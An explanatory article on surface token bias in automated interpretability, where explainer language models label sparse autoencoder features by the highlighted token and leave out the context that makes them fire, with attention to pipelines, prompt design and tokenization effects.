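# Surface token bias in language-model explanations of network features

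## What does it mean for a feature's label to stop at the token?

Surface token bias is a recurring error in automated interpretability, the practice of using one language model to describe the inner parts of another. The describing model receives text excerpts with certain words highlighted and writes a short label for what those words have in common. Often the label just names the words. That is fine when the words alone determine where the highlights fall, but when the highlights depend on the subject of the passage or a phrase just before them, the label leaves out that context.

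### Tokens, activations and features

A language model cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or line breaks, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer rewrites it, partly by drawing in information from earlier tokens. The numbers at any point in this process are the model's activations. By the middle of the stack, the list at the token "bank" encodes that word along with information from earlier words in the sentence, such as "mortgage" or "river". An activation therefore occurs at one particular token, but its cause can be anything in the text up to and including that token. A label that stops at the token identifies where the activation occurs but leaves out any earlier text that helped cause it.

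The obvious thing to describe is a neuron, a single number computed inside a layer. Neurons make poor units, though. Most of them are "polysemantic", meaning that they fire in contexts that can differ a great deal, as Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) note in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rebuild the first model's activations out of a few active parts at a time. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give the standard form. For a vector of activations x, the encoder computes

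f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),

where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the decoder rebuilds the original as

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Training balances accurate reconstruction against the number of non-zero entries in f, and typically fewer than 1% are non-zero for any one input. Each entry is called a latent, and it fires on a token when its value there is above zero. The SAE in *DECODE*, trained on one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9b, expands 3,584 numbers into 16,384 latents. "Feature" means whatever unit a label is supposed to describe, whether a latent or a neuron.

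The latents of a trained SAE are numbered but not labeled, so someone has to find out what each one responds to. Language models write the descriptions because SAEs usually have between 16,384 and 262,144 latents, too many to inspect by hand.

### The labelling pipeline

At OpenAI, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced a method that later work followed in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. It uses language models in three roles. The subject model, here GPT-2 XL, contains the features to be described. The explainer, GPT-4, writes the labels. The scorer, also GPT-4, grades each label by using it to predict where the feature fires. OpenAI released labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons and conceded that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons had a label that scored 0.8 or better.

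Later pipelines keep this structure but change the details. Paulo and colleagues' pipeline is a useful example because several other groups have borrowed parts of it.

Labeling features starts with running a corpus through the subject model and recording where every feature fires. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens, mostly web text, in passages of 256 tokens. Even with that much text, 30% of the latents in one SAE with about 131,000 latents per layer fired no more than 200 times, and 15% never fired. The explainer has few or no examples of these latents firing to work from.

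The choice of excerpts can also change the label a good deal. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Bills and colleagues took the five excerpts on which a neuron fired most strongly, out of 60,000 of 64 tokens each. Paulo and colleagues showed forty excerpts of 32 tokens, and got better scores when they drew these from the whole range of firing strengths. For one latent, the strongest excerpts led to a label about the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Excerpts from the whole range led to a label that also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and this clumsier label predicted the latent's firing better.

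The excerpts then need marks showing where the feature fired. Bills and colleagues listed the tokens one per line with a number beside each. Lee and colleagues objected that this made the text hard to follow and the prompt very long. One of their alternatives was to leave the text whole and put brackets around the strongly firing tokens. Paulo and colleagues do much the same, and add the firing strengths after each excerpt. One of their sample excerpts reads "and he was over the moon to find", with "over the moon" between delimiters and the strengths 5, 6 and 9 listed below.

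The explainer receives the marked excerpts with an instruction to describe the pattern briefly. For the set containing "over the moon", the prompt gives the example answer "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." That answer covers both the marked words and the tone of the surrounding text, as a good label should when both matter. Labelling a million features with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer costs about $200.

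Finally the scorer receives the label, without the activations, and makes predictions. Three ways of scoring recur in the literature:

- **Simulation.** The scorer predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token of an excerpt, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and the real strengths.
- **Detection.** The scorer sees whole excerpts, unmarked, and decides which of them make the feature fire.
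- **Fuzzing.** The scorer sees excerpts with tokens marked, some correctly and some at random, and decides which markings are right.

Detection and fuzzing cost at least five times less than simulation. The two also test different things, so a label that names the right tokens but not the contexts can score high on fuzzing and noticeably lower on detection.

### What a label can name

Saying exactly what a label leaves out requires a list of what it could have included. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) compiled such a list in *Semantic Regexes* while designing a structured language for labels. They surveyed thousands of features by hand on Neuronpedia, a public website that shows features with their labels and activating excerpts, and added categories until they could describe every feature they had examined.

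The narrowest label names an exact token or string, such as "color" in "a splash of color". A broader label names a word in all its forms, so that "colors" and "coloring" also count. A still broader label names a class of meanings, such as colours, which includes both "red" and "blue". Any of these labels can also include a condition on the context. For example, a label for colour words in political text would match the "Green" of "Green Party" but not the "green" of "green apple".

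A label can specify which words a feature fires on, whether narrowly as an exact token or more broadly as a word or class of meaning, and the context in which it fires on them. It can get one of these right and the other wrong.

Suppose a latent fires only on the token "bank", and only when the preceding text is about money. Here are three labels an explainer might write for it, and what each would predict for three sentences.

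| Sentence | Does the latent fire? | "The word 'bank'" | "The word 'bank' in text about finance" | "Banking and finance" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With her wages in her purse, she walked to the bank. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The canoe drifted towards the bank. | No | Yes | No | No |
| The lender raised its mortgage rates. | No | No | No | Yes |

"The word 'bank'" is a token-identity label, meaning one that stops at the token. It covers every case in which the latent fires, but it also wrongly covers the canoe sentence. "Banking and finance" makes the opposite error, over-abstraction. It identifies the subject but omits the word, so it wrongly covers the lender sentence. Only the middle label is correct for all three sentences.

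Even the middle label is a little loose. Models of this kind compute the activation at a token only from that token and the ones before it. If a passage opened with "The bank raised its mortgage rates", the latent might well be inactive on "bank", because nothing about money would have appeared yet. A more exact label would be "the word 'bank' after talk of money". How precise a short label should be is a matter of judgment.

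In a July 2024 post, EleutherAI, the research group behind the Paulo pipeline, treats a label as a classifier that sorts text into places where the feature fires and places where it does not. Recall is the share of the feature's firings that the label covers, and precision is the share of the places the label covers where the feature fires. The post's example is a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "stop" has high recall but low precision. A label that specifies "stop" only after "don't" is precise but misses every "stop" after "won't".

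A token-identity label for a context-dependent feature typically covers nearly all of the feature's real firings, but it also implies many that don't occur, and how many depends on the corpus. If a feature fires on "bank" only in its financial sense, and seven in ten uses of the word are financial, the label "the word 'bank'" is right seven times in ten, which is often enough to pass a quick look.

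The problem has been known since the method was introduced. In the contributions list of the 2023 OpenAI paper, Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with being the first to notice that the labels were overly broad.

### When a token-identity label is an error

Surface token bias is a mismatch between a label and a feature, so the label's wording alone can't establish it. Let *a*(*t*, *c*) be the strength with which a feature fires on token *t* after context *c*. A token-identity label implies that *a*(*t*, *c*) does not depend on *c*, which is true of some features. "The word 'bank'" is a bad label for the invented latent, but it would be a perfect one for a latent that fires on every "bank", including those that refer to riverbanks.

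Bills and colleagues used a baseline that expresses the same claim numerically. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes it as a lookup table that stores a neuron's average activation on each token and ignores everything else. A label that names only tokens can be good if the table predicts the feature well. But if the feature's activation on the same token varies with the surrounding text, neither the table nor the label captures that variation.

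Models reasoning through a problem often write "wait" when they abandon one approach for another, so a feature that fires on "wait" looks like it detects backtracking. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, point to a feature that fires on "wait" in backtracking passages but also in passages with no reasoning in them. They contrast "Please wait by the entrance", which contains the word but no backtracking, with "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", which describes backtracking without using the word. For a feature like theirs, "the word 'wait'" is a more accurate label than "backtracking".

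Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested a latent in Llama 3.1 8B labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". It fired mainly on tokens that followed "cup of" or "drank". It fired on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" alone. The label names a class of meanings rather than a specific token, but like a token-identity label, it leaves out the preceding phrase that makes the latent fire. It describes only the words that presumably follow those phrases most often in ordinary text, such as "wine" and "coffee".

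A label can also fail through no fault of the explainer. Some latents fire on excerpts with no common pattern, so no label could be right for them. Kim and colleagues call this "Noisy Activation" and blame the SAE. They blame the explainer for "Missed Context", where the label omits a shared topic, domain or tone, and for "Missed Syntax", where it omits a surface pattern such as a common word-ending. Surface token bias mostly falls under Missed Context, although a condition like "after 'don't'" fits neither description well.

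Three interpretability researchers each sorted some of the Gemma SAE's 16,384 latents into these categories by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest. For the three researchers, respectively, this put 731, 243 and 590 latents under Missed Context, compared with more than 7,000 each under Noisy Activation. The Missed Context counts deserve little weight because each is based on only two or three hand-labelled latents. The finding that noise is the larger problem is more reliable because all three researchers reached it independently.

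### Who relies on labels

The simplest use of a label is search. A researcher who wants to know how a model handles a subject types a word into a site like Neuronpedia and reads the results. If the invented latent were labeled "the word 'bank'", someone looking for finance features could easily miss it, and someone studying word senses would find it but think it ignores the word's sense. Labels can also make different features look alike. Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features with "coffee" in the label across the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Three of them shared the label "references to coffee", but they fired differently on the same passage and affected the model's output differently.

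Circuit analysis depends more heavily on labels. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use interpretable features to draw graphs of a model's computation on a given prompt. To follow such a graph, an analyst has to know what each feature stands for, and usually groups related features into supernodes. Boggust and colleagues say that even recent work of this kind needed skilled people to relabel features by hand. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a language model groups the features using their labels. The pipeline ignores a feature's layer, its position in the prompt and the flow of influence between features. Its annotations are still useful, but it has little means of correcting a bad label. If the "bank" latent is labeled as a plain word detector, the analyst may look elsewhere for the step at which the model worked out which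 kind of bank was meant, even though the latent's firing already reflects that distinction.

A wrong label also leads to the wrong intervention in steering, which means turning a feature up or down while the model runs to change what it writes. One of the three latents labelled "references to coffee" fires on the token "coff". Ronge and colleagues suppressed it strongly and gave the model a sentence about a funeral at which five people "lowered the". Unsteered, the model continued with a coffin. With the latent suppressed, it avoided that word and used others, such as "casket". The coffee label was too abstract, but a token-identity label would mislead in the other direction. If an engineer suppressed the invented latent to rid a model of the word "bank", the model would still use the word for riverbanks.

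## Why do explainer models fall back on the words that fire?

An explainer can label the invented latent "the word 'bank'" without misreading the excerpts, because every excerpt it received contained "bank" and the latent fired on that word each time. The bias starts with the pipeline's choice of excerpts, and the layout and wording of the prompt can make it worse.

### The excerpts fit both labels

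Let T stand for the label "the word 'bank'" and C for "the word 'bank' after talk of money". Suppose the pipeline shows ten excerpts, all about money, and the latent fires on "bank" in every one. Features are noisy, so suppose also that the true label, whichever it is, correctly predicts what the latent does on any given "bank" 95% of the time. Then

P(ten firings | T) = 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

P(ten firings | C) = 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60.

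The excerpts fit both labels equally well, so the explainer's choice depends on its prior preference. If that preference is four to one for the shorter label, T, then T has a probability of 80% before the first excerpt and still has 80% after the tenth, or after a hundred more of the same kind.

Now add the sentence about the canoe drifting towards the bank, on which the latent does not fire. That outcome has a probability of 0.05 under T and 0.95 under C. The odds in favour of T become

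4 × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.21,

which is a probability of about 17%. A single non-firing "bank" outweighs any number of firings.

The four-to-one preference is made up, and the real ratio probably varies with the explainer and the prompt. Some preference for the shorter label is likely, though, because most pipelines ask for short labels. Bills and colleagues list their focus on short explanations as a limitation of their method, since a neuron's behaviour may be too complex to describe briefly.

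Explainers get some negative evidence, since every unmarked word in an excerpt is a place where the feature did not fire. But this evidence corrects a label that is too abstract much more easily than one that names only the token. In a passage about mortgages, a feature that fires on "bank" doesn't fire on "lender", "loan" or "rates". This is strong evidence against the label "banking and finance" but no evidence against "the word 'bank'". Activating excerpts contain many other words in the right context, but they show the token outside that context only by chance, for instance when a passage uses "bank" once before money comes up and again afterwards.

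*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in "ten years' experience under one's belt". Its label was "belt". The label is close, and any excerpt containing the expression also contains the word. But new sentences that a language model wrote from the label alone did not reliably make the feature fire.

A label implies that a feature activates on "all and only" the texts that match it, in the words of *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). Excerpts chosen because the feature fired can test whether it fires only on matching texts. Testing whether it fires on all of them requires matching texts chosen without regard to whether the feature fires. The label "the word 'bank'" fails this second test because the feature doesn't fire on every use of the word. The study tested GPT-4's labels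 for GPT-2 XL neurons in both ways and found high error rates even among the most confident labels.

There is also direct evidence that counterexamples help. Bills and colleagues got higher scores when they asked GPT-4 to propose possible counterexamples and then revise its labels based on how the neurons responded. The higher scores reflect corrections to all kinds of errors, so they don't show how much of the gain came from fixing labels that named only the token.

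In principle, an explainer could reach C without any counterexample. Suppose it knows that the ten excerpts are a random sample of the latent's firings, and that seven in ten uses of "bank" are financial. If T were true, about three of the ten excerpts would be about rivers, blood banks or banking aircraft. The chance of drawing none would be 0.7^10, or about 3%, so seeing none would lower the probability of T from 80% to about 10%. The inference is much weaker when the context is nearly always present. If 95% of uses were financial, the explainer would need 58 random excerpts to learn as much as from the one canoe counterexample. The inference also requires a random sample, which many pipelines don't provide.

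### The strongest excerpts resemble one another

Many pipelines show the explainer the excerpts on which a feature fires most strongly. A feature that fires strongly on "bank" in mortgage documents and weakly on "bank" in passages about rivers can have the same top five excerpts as a feature that never fires in passages about rivers. So the absence of rivers from the top five is poor evidence that the feature is limited to mortgage documents. A fifth excerpt that is nearly a copy of the first also adds little information.

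Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) connect this directly to surface token bias in *SAE Interprets MoE*. They studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer sends a token to a few of its 128 sub-networks, called experts. To find out what each expert in a layer is responsible for, they trained an SAE with 1,048,576 latents on the layer's output, worked out which latents each expert mainly drives, and had GPT-5.5 label up to 2,000 of those latents per expert.

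Labels that only named the token would have been especially misleading here. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether experts specialise in subjects or merely in certain tokens, and such labels would have made the experts look like token processors whatever they were really doing. For example, one latent fires only on the operator "<=" in a binary search, a standard method for finding an item in a sorted list. GPT-5.5 labelled it "Binary search loop condition", whereas the label "<=" would have hidden the connection to algorithms.

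For each latent, Zhuo and colleagues ran 1.5 billion tokens of text through the model and collected the 64-token passages where the latent fired. They report that the strongest passages are "often highly similar to one another" and that this biases the explainer toward "the literal surface pattern" they share. To counter this, they show the explainer the five strongest passages and five drawn at random from the rest of the latent's firings. They tell the explainer in the prompt to read both sets because the random one guards against over-fitting to extreme cases.

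The researchers report no comparison between labels written with the random passages and labels written without them. Their evidence for both the bias and the remedy is what they noticed while building the pipeline. They presumably read a great many labels, so their observations carry some weight, but we can't tell from them how large the bias is or how much the remedy helps. Paulo and colleagues got better scores with excerpts from across the whole range of firing strengths, which is consistent with these observations.

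How much the random passages can help depends on the feature. If a latent fires on many financial words but most strongly on "bank", its top five passages might all contain "bank", but a random five would probably include "loan" or "deposit", which would rule out the token-identity label. The invented latent fires only on "bank" after talk of money, so all ten of its passages would show "bank" in that context. The random five would help only through the sampling argument, by cutting the odds for T from 4:1 to about 2:3, and only if the explainer reasons about how the passages were chosen. Zhuo and colleagues do not test whether GPT-5.5 does this.

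Puri and colleagues use a milder remedy. They delete duplicate sentences from the corpus and then draw at random from a feature's 1,000 strongest examples, although those are still only the top 0.001% of the data. They also tried showing the explainer more examples. For SAE latents, going from five to fifty raised average clarity from 0.56 to 0.60. Clarity runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how reliably text written from a label makes the feature fire more strongly than ordinary text does. A small gain would be expected from the likelihood calculation, because the added examples also come from the strongest firings and so include no counterexamples.

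### The layout of the prompt

Features fire on tokens, so any format has to point to those tokens. Some formats make the surrounding text easier for the explainer to read than others.

When fewer than a fifth of the tokens fire, the prompt that Bills and colleagues use can follow its one-per-line list with a second copy that omits tokens with zero activation. This second list shows the firing words without their context. Delimiters isolate those words less because they leave the sentence whole.

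The prompt in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) includes each token's position and full sentence, such as "running" at position 3 in "She is running in the park". But the question is what "these tokens have in common", and the sample answers, "-ing verbs of human behavior" and "past time expressions", both describe the tokens themselves. An explainer could take every sentence into account and still reasonably describe only the tokens, because a remark about the surrounding passage would not seem to answer the question.

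Neuronpedia goes furthest in separating tokens from text. Its prompt Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* imitates the one Anthropic used to label features for its attribution graphs, and a simpler version is Neuronpedia's *np_max-act*. Both cut excerpts to 24 tokens around the strongest firing and show the strongest-firing token separately. Some labels on the site include the explainer's reasoning by accident, and these show the evidence arriving as four lists:

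- the strongest-firing tokens
- the tokens that come right after them
- the tokens whose probability the feature raises in the model's output
- the excerpts themselves

In one such trace on Neuronpedia, the explainer goes through the lists in that order as "Method 1" to "Method 4". The words in the third list all concern detectors, so it writes the label "say detectors". It adds that the excerpts, which discuss particle physics, support this label but are "not needed beyond Method 3". The label describes what the feature makes the model write, so it isn't a token-identity label. But an explainer working in the same order could stop at the first list whenever one word fills it.

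The choice of lists is also odd for a feature that depends on context. A feature's activation depends only on the current token and the text before it, but the list that isolates some context gives the token *after*. The preceding words appear only in the excerpts. For a feature with the top token "fact", the explainer on Neuronpedia called the list of following tokens "key" and gave "fact" followed by common word parts as its explanation. Those word parts come after the token, so they can't have affected the activation. The excerpts include "factories" and the software package "factoextra" as well as "fact-checking", so the feature may well detect the token "fact" regardless of what follows it.

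When the strongest tokens differ, explainers turn to the context. The top tokens for another feature on Neuronpedia included "Importance", "Everywhere", "Kill" and "Zebra". No token-identity label could cover these. The explainer compared them with the excerpts and produced "famous titles and their continuation". In a third Neuronpedia case, one candidate label was a list of fragments such as "wydd" and "Cym", but the explainer chose "Celtic languages and culture". These traces fit the likelihood argument well, since varied tokens are evidence against T. But they are only a few accidental examples, and a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer.

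In a controlled comparison, Puri and colleagues tested two layouts: sentences with delimiters around the firing words, and plain sentences each followed by a list of its most active words and their strengths. The second layout, which is fairly close to Neuronpedia's separate token list, did slightly better. Average clarity rose from 0.57 to 0.59 for SAE latents and stayed at 0.67 for neurons, while the two other measures of how well labels match firing rose by 0.02 or 0.03. Puri and colleagues note that this contradicts an earlier result from Choi and colleagues (2024). Differences this small suggest that the layout matters little on average, but the effect could be larger for context-dependent features, because the averages mix those with every other kind.

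Neuronpedia's own labels allow a rougher comparison. The site shows a sample of recent labels for each prompt, and the share that are a single word varies a great deal between prompts. The table adds three more prompts to the two above, given here with their Neuronpedia names: the OpenAI format (*oai_token-act-pair*), a modified version from May 2025 (*np_token-act-pair-logits*), and a looser prompt for stronger explainers (*np_acts-logits-general*).

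| Prompt | Evidence shown | Instruction on length | One-word labels out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *oai_token-act-pair* | Token and strength pairs | One sentence | 0 |
| *np_token-act-pair-logits* | The same pairs, plus tokens the feature promotes | Be more concise | 5 |
| *np_acts-logits-general* | Separate token lists and excerpts | 3 to 20 words, though one word may do | 4 |
| *np_max-act-logits* | Separate token lists and excerpts | Not stated | 12 |
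| *np_max-act* | Top tokens and excerpts | Forced to be concise | 15 |

The pair format produced one-word labels only after someone added a request for brevity, and separate token lists produced few when the explainer could write a phrase. If anything, the request for brevity seems to matter more than the layout. But the features and explainers differ from row to row, and a one-word label doesn't always just name a token. "Nanotechnology", for example, names a subject. Even a label that does name a token may be a good one, such as "or" for a feature that fires on every "or".

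Weak explainers don't fully explain the bias either, because more capable models also fall back on the words that fire. Under *np_max-act*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled a feature "so" when its displayed excerpt read "presented so far", and GPT-5 labeled one "self" when it was shown on "self-monitoring".

Sometimes the same feature has labels from two prompts. For one latent on Neuronpedia, the label from the pair format was 'instances of the word "explain" and its variations, indicating a focus on clarifying information', while the label from the list format was '"explain" or "explanation"'. The longer label is no more contextual than the shorter one, because its second half glosses the word and adds no condition on when the feature fires. For another latent on Neuronpedia, the list format led to "math problems" and the pair format to the words "Let's", "think" and "step", the opposite of what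 we would expect if token lists pulled labels toward tokens. In both cases, the two labels came from different explainers, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the prompt.

### Rules that favour the token, and rules against it

Some prompts include an explicit instruction to focus on the tokens. Puri and colleagues instruct the explainer to describe the highlighted tokens while "ignoring broader sentence context unless absolutely necessary". If one token or a group of similar tokens fires repeatedly, the explainer should centre its analysis on them. One worked example has three sentences with "all" highlighted and gives the answer "Presence of the word 'all'". An explainer following these rules would likely write "belt" for the belt feature.

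The same prompt also has parts that encourage the use of context. It includes a reminder that a firing depends only on the preceding words, and the answer in its other worked example is a broad one about American deterrence policy and its moral stance on global threats. Puri and colleagues tuned the wording by examining the labels it produced, and those labels had higher average clarity than the ones they took from Neuronpedia (0.57 against 0.43). So the rule to ignore context can't do severe harm overall. It may help with features that respond to a single token and hurt the rest. The comparison can't separate these effects, because the two sets of labels also came from different data and prompts.

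Bills and colleagues ask the explainer for one sentence on what the neuron is looking for and tell it not to list example words. Neuronpedia's looser prompt also bans listing tokens, judging by the rules its explainer repeats in a leaked trace. It also forbids openings such as "words related to". Banning these openings makes labels tidier but less clear, because a reader who sees the label "network" can't tell whether it refers to the word or the subject.

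Zhuo and colleagues have the most elaborate rules against surface labels. Their prompt bans "xxx tokens", "xxx words" and "xxx-related", as well as descriptions of the feature itself, such as "activates on nouns". The explainer should write "sentence-ending punctuation" instead of "punctuation tokens". The reading order is also nearly the reverse of Neuronpedia's. The explainer first looks for a topic, register or situation that the passages share, then examines the strongest tokens, and finally looks for a single pattern that explains every firing. EleutherAI tried a less strict version of the same idea, a step-by-step prompt in which the explainer first lists a few "activating and contextual tokens" together, in the hope of capturing how the two relate.

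The ban covers only a particular phrasing, so the explainer can easily give a token-identity label in another form, such as "bank" on its own. For a feature that really does fire on every "bank", the ban also rules out the plainest accurate description and may push the explainer toward a grander one. Another rule tells the explainer to reject any hypothesis that an example contradicts. This is sound advice, but all ten examples show the feature firing, so they will seldom contradict a token-identity label for a feature like the "bank" latent.

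Zhuo and colleagues also give the explainer evidence from outside the passages. It sees the ten tokens the latent most promotes in the model's output and the ten it most suppresses. It is also told how deep in the network the latent lies, with a note that shallow layers tend to hold features for specific words and local patterns while middle layers hold more abstract ones. They call this note a tiebreaker that stronger evidence should override, but activating passages tend to fit a token-identity label and a context-dependent one equally well. In the likelihood calculation, the note would change the four-to-one starting preference, raising it for a latent in layer 4 and lowering it for one in layer 30, and the passages might do nothing to correct it. A context-dependent feature in an early layer could therefore get a token-identity label partly because of its depth. The explainer may also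 answer "Uninterpretable", and it must rate its confidence as high, medium or low. Neither option protects much against this error, because ten passages that all show "bank" firing look coherent and would seem to justify high confidence.

Puri and colleagues found that clarity rose from 0.53 with no worked examples to 0.61 with twenty, and from 0.39 with the smallest explainer to 0.61 with GPT-4o. They did not test the effect of the instruction to ignore context, and Zhuo and colleagues did not test the effect of their ban. Running the same features and excerpts through either prompt with and without its rule would show how much the wording matters, provided the results for context-dependent features were analyzed separately.

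## How do tokenization and formatting distort labels?

The highlighted token is often a piece of a word, a full stop or an invisible marker, but a label such as "the word 'bank'" presupposes that it is a word. When it isn't, the highlight may have little to do with what made the feature fire.

### Words that light up on their last piece

A subword tokenizer splits text into strings from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own entry, while rarer words are split into pieces. The tokenizer in *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), a version of GPT-2's with the vocabulary cut from 50,000 entries to 5,000, splits "wavelength" into "wa", "vel" and "ength". A feature for wavelengths is unlikely to fire on "wa", because the model processes the pieces in order and the word is not complete until "ength".

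Models seem to assemble a multi-token word at its final token. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) decoded the activations at that token back into text. The full word usually appeared after three to five layers, though some words took up to fifteen, and 23% of multi-token words never appeared.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out how this happens in Llama 2 7B. They took words that have their own token, fed them to the model in two pieces, and compared the late activation at the second piece with the activation for the intact word. The similarity was 0.91 for "poor" split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error" split into "err" and "or". They then ran "error" again and changed the output of one early layer's attention, the component that brings in information from earlier tokens. They replaced its output at "or" with its output for "poor". Across 6,409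 such pairs, this replacement moved the activation 53% of the way to the other word. The next component in the layer combines the information from attention with the local piece. The two components played the same roles in twelve models, though the process took between one and ten layers. The experiments only covered words that were split artificially. Busigin and Pinter could not test rare words and names that always come in pieces, because these have no single-token version to compare with.

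If a tokenizer splits "error" into "err" and "or", a feature for the word would fire on "or". The label "the fragment 'or'" would, like other token-identity labels, leave out context, in this case the first half of the same word, so it would wrongly cover "poor". An explainer that is given the whole sentence with "or" between delimiters can easily fix the label because "err" comes right before "or", but one that starts from a separate list of top tokens is given only "or".

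Some automatic labels describe only spelling. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. One of the three neurons in the group they call "say Austin" has the automatic label "words ending in 'un'". Of 20 candidate labels, this one best predicted where the neuron fires. It may be accurate about that, but a reader couldn't guess from it that the neuron helps produce "Austin".

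A latent can also fire before the last token of a word. Every coffee-related latent that Ronge and colleagues found to be active on "cappuccino" fired only on "app", before most of the word had appeared. Perhaps "c" and "app" already make the rest easy to guess. The labels of these latents mention coffee rather than phone software, which suggests that explainers can use the whole word and not just the fragment. But Ronge and colleagues found the latents by searching for labels containing "coffee", so their sample would have excluded any latent labeled "app".

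### Is the coffee on coffins a shared fragment?

Suppressing a latent labeled "references to coffee" made Llama 3.1 8B write "casket" instead of "coffin". The latent fires on the token "coff", which occurs in "coffin" and in "coffeeshop" written as one word. The common word "coffee" is a separate token, and the latent did not fire on it in a passage about espresso and baristas, even though the label names it. This is a tokenization error, but it is the opposite of surface token bias, because an explainer that had described only the token would have been right.

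The latent's effect on the model's output is less clear. When Ronge and colleagues turned it up tenfold, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. At fifty times, the output broke down into "Coffe Coffe Coffe". Either the latent also promotes the separate token "coffee", or the model spelled the word out from "coff", but the published text doesn't show which.

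Ronge and colleagues list, without comment, a layer 1 latent in the same model with the label "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins". Most likely, its excerpts contained both words, and the explainer treated them as two subjects when the only pattern was the shared string "coff".

Ronge and colleagues' Morocco example looks similar but may have another cause. A latent labelled "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" also fires on "morsel" and "morals", and turning it up made the model write "morning" repeatedly. They attribute this to the token "mor". But "morning" is common enough that it very probably has its own token, in which case the words share the letters "mor" but not a token.

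### One word, several tokens

Most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so "Bank" at the start of a line, "bank" in mid-sentence and "bank" straight after a bracket are three different tokens. A latent may fire on all of them or on just one, and the label "the word 'bank'" could describe either case.

Capitalisation can also make a label suggest more dependence on context than the latent has. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Neuronpedia label for a Gemma 2 2B latent: "the phrase 'The' at the start of sentences". The capitalised token occurs mostly at the start of sentences, so a latent that detected only the token would get the same label. Only a mid-sentence "The", such as one in a book title, could show whether the latent also depends on position.

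Explainers sometimes focus on the space before a word. One label in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes a latent that responds to sentence boundaries, meaning full stops and "space-prefixed small tokens" such as " of", " un" and " stops". Nearly every English word in mid-sentence has a space before it, so "space-prefixed" barely narrows down the tokens, and " of" hardly marks a sentence boundary. If a tokenizer leaves spaces as separate tokens, as the reduced one in *Embryology of a Language Model* often does, the highlighted token can be just a space.

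Inflection also gives one word several tokens, and a label may name only one of them. Arora and colleagues examined a neuron whose automatic label for positive activations was the presence of the token "podem", Portuguese for "they can". Inspecting it by hand, they found a broader, though not very clean, pattern of plural forms of the verb "to be able to" in both Spanish and Portuguese. No study seems to have measured how often spaces, capitals or inflections distort a label, so these cases show only that it happens.

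### Full stops, line breaks and the start of the text

Models store a good deal of information at full stops, even though a full stop means very little by itself. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes swapping activations between texts with different sentiments. Swapping them at the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of swapping them at the phrase that expressed the preference. With 22 irrelevant tokens inserted after the phrase, the ratio rose to 1.15, so the full stops then had the larger effect. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for GPT-2, where setting only the activations at full stops to zero in an early layer was enough to make performance low. In *LLM-Microscope* (2025), Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues deleted articles, commas and other small words from test questions and long passages,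 and models did worse even when the deleted tokens were irrelevant to the task.

Suppose a latent fires on full stops that end angry sentences. Only the "." is highlighted, so the label "sentence-ending punctuation" fits every excerpt even though it leaves out the anger. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* lists at least seven latents in a punctuation group, with labels such as "sentence-final periods" and "sentence-ending full stops". Some of these may respond to different kinds of preceding sentence, which the labels don't mention, since it is hard to see why the SAE would learn so many latents that only detect the ends of sentences. This is a guess from the labels alone, and checking it would require the excerpts. Line breaks raise the same problem and are harder to notice, because a highlighted line break can look like a gap in a prompt that lists one token per line.

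Many models insert a marker at the start of a text. Nothing comes before it, so a latent's activation there is the same for every text. Ronge and colleagues found latents that activate far more strongly on this marker than on ordinary words, sometimes by orders of magnitude, including one labelled "phrases related to weight loss and body shaping techniques". If a pipeline ranks excerpts by strongest activation and keeps the marker, such a latent's top excerpts are texts that include their own beginning, and any topic they share is a coincidence. If the pipeline drops the marker, the label describes only the weaker activations. Those labels can still be useful, since steering with the weight-loss latent, and with one for monetary values, changed the output in line with the label, though a little erratically.

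### Broken characters and invisible spelling

Many tokenizers split characters that have no token of their own into raw bytes. A Japanese or Devanagari character usually takes three bytes in UTF-8, so a rare one can spread over two or three tokens, none of which is a printable character. If a feature fires on the last of these tokens, the highlighted text given to the explainer is a placeholder symbol. The explainer then cannot even identify the token, and has to base its label on the script or the subject of the text. Ronge and colleagues showed that one coffee latent fires on coffee terms in German and Japanese as well as English, so a feature can respond to the same concept in different scripts. They did not study byte fragments, and the size of this problem is unknown.

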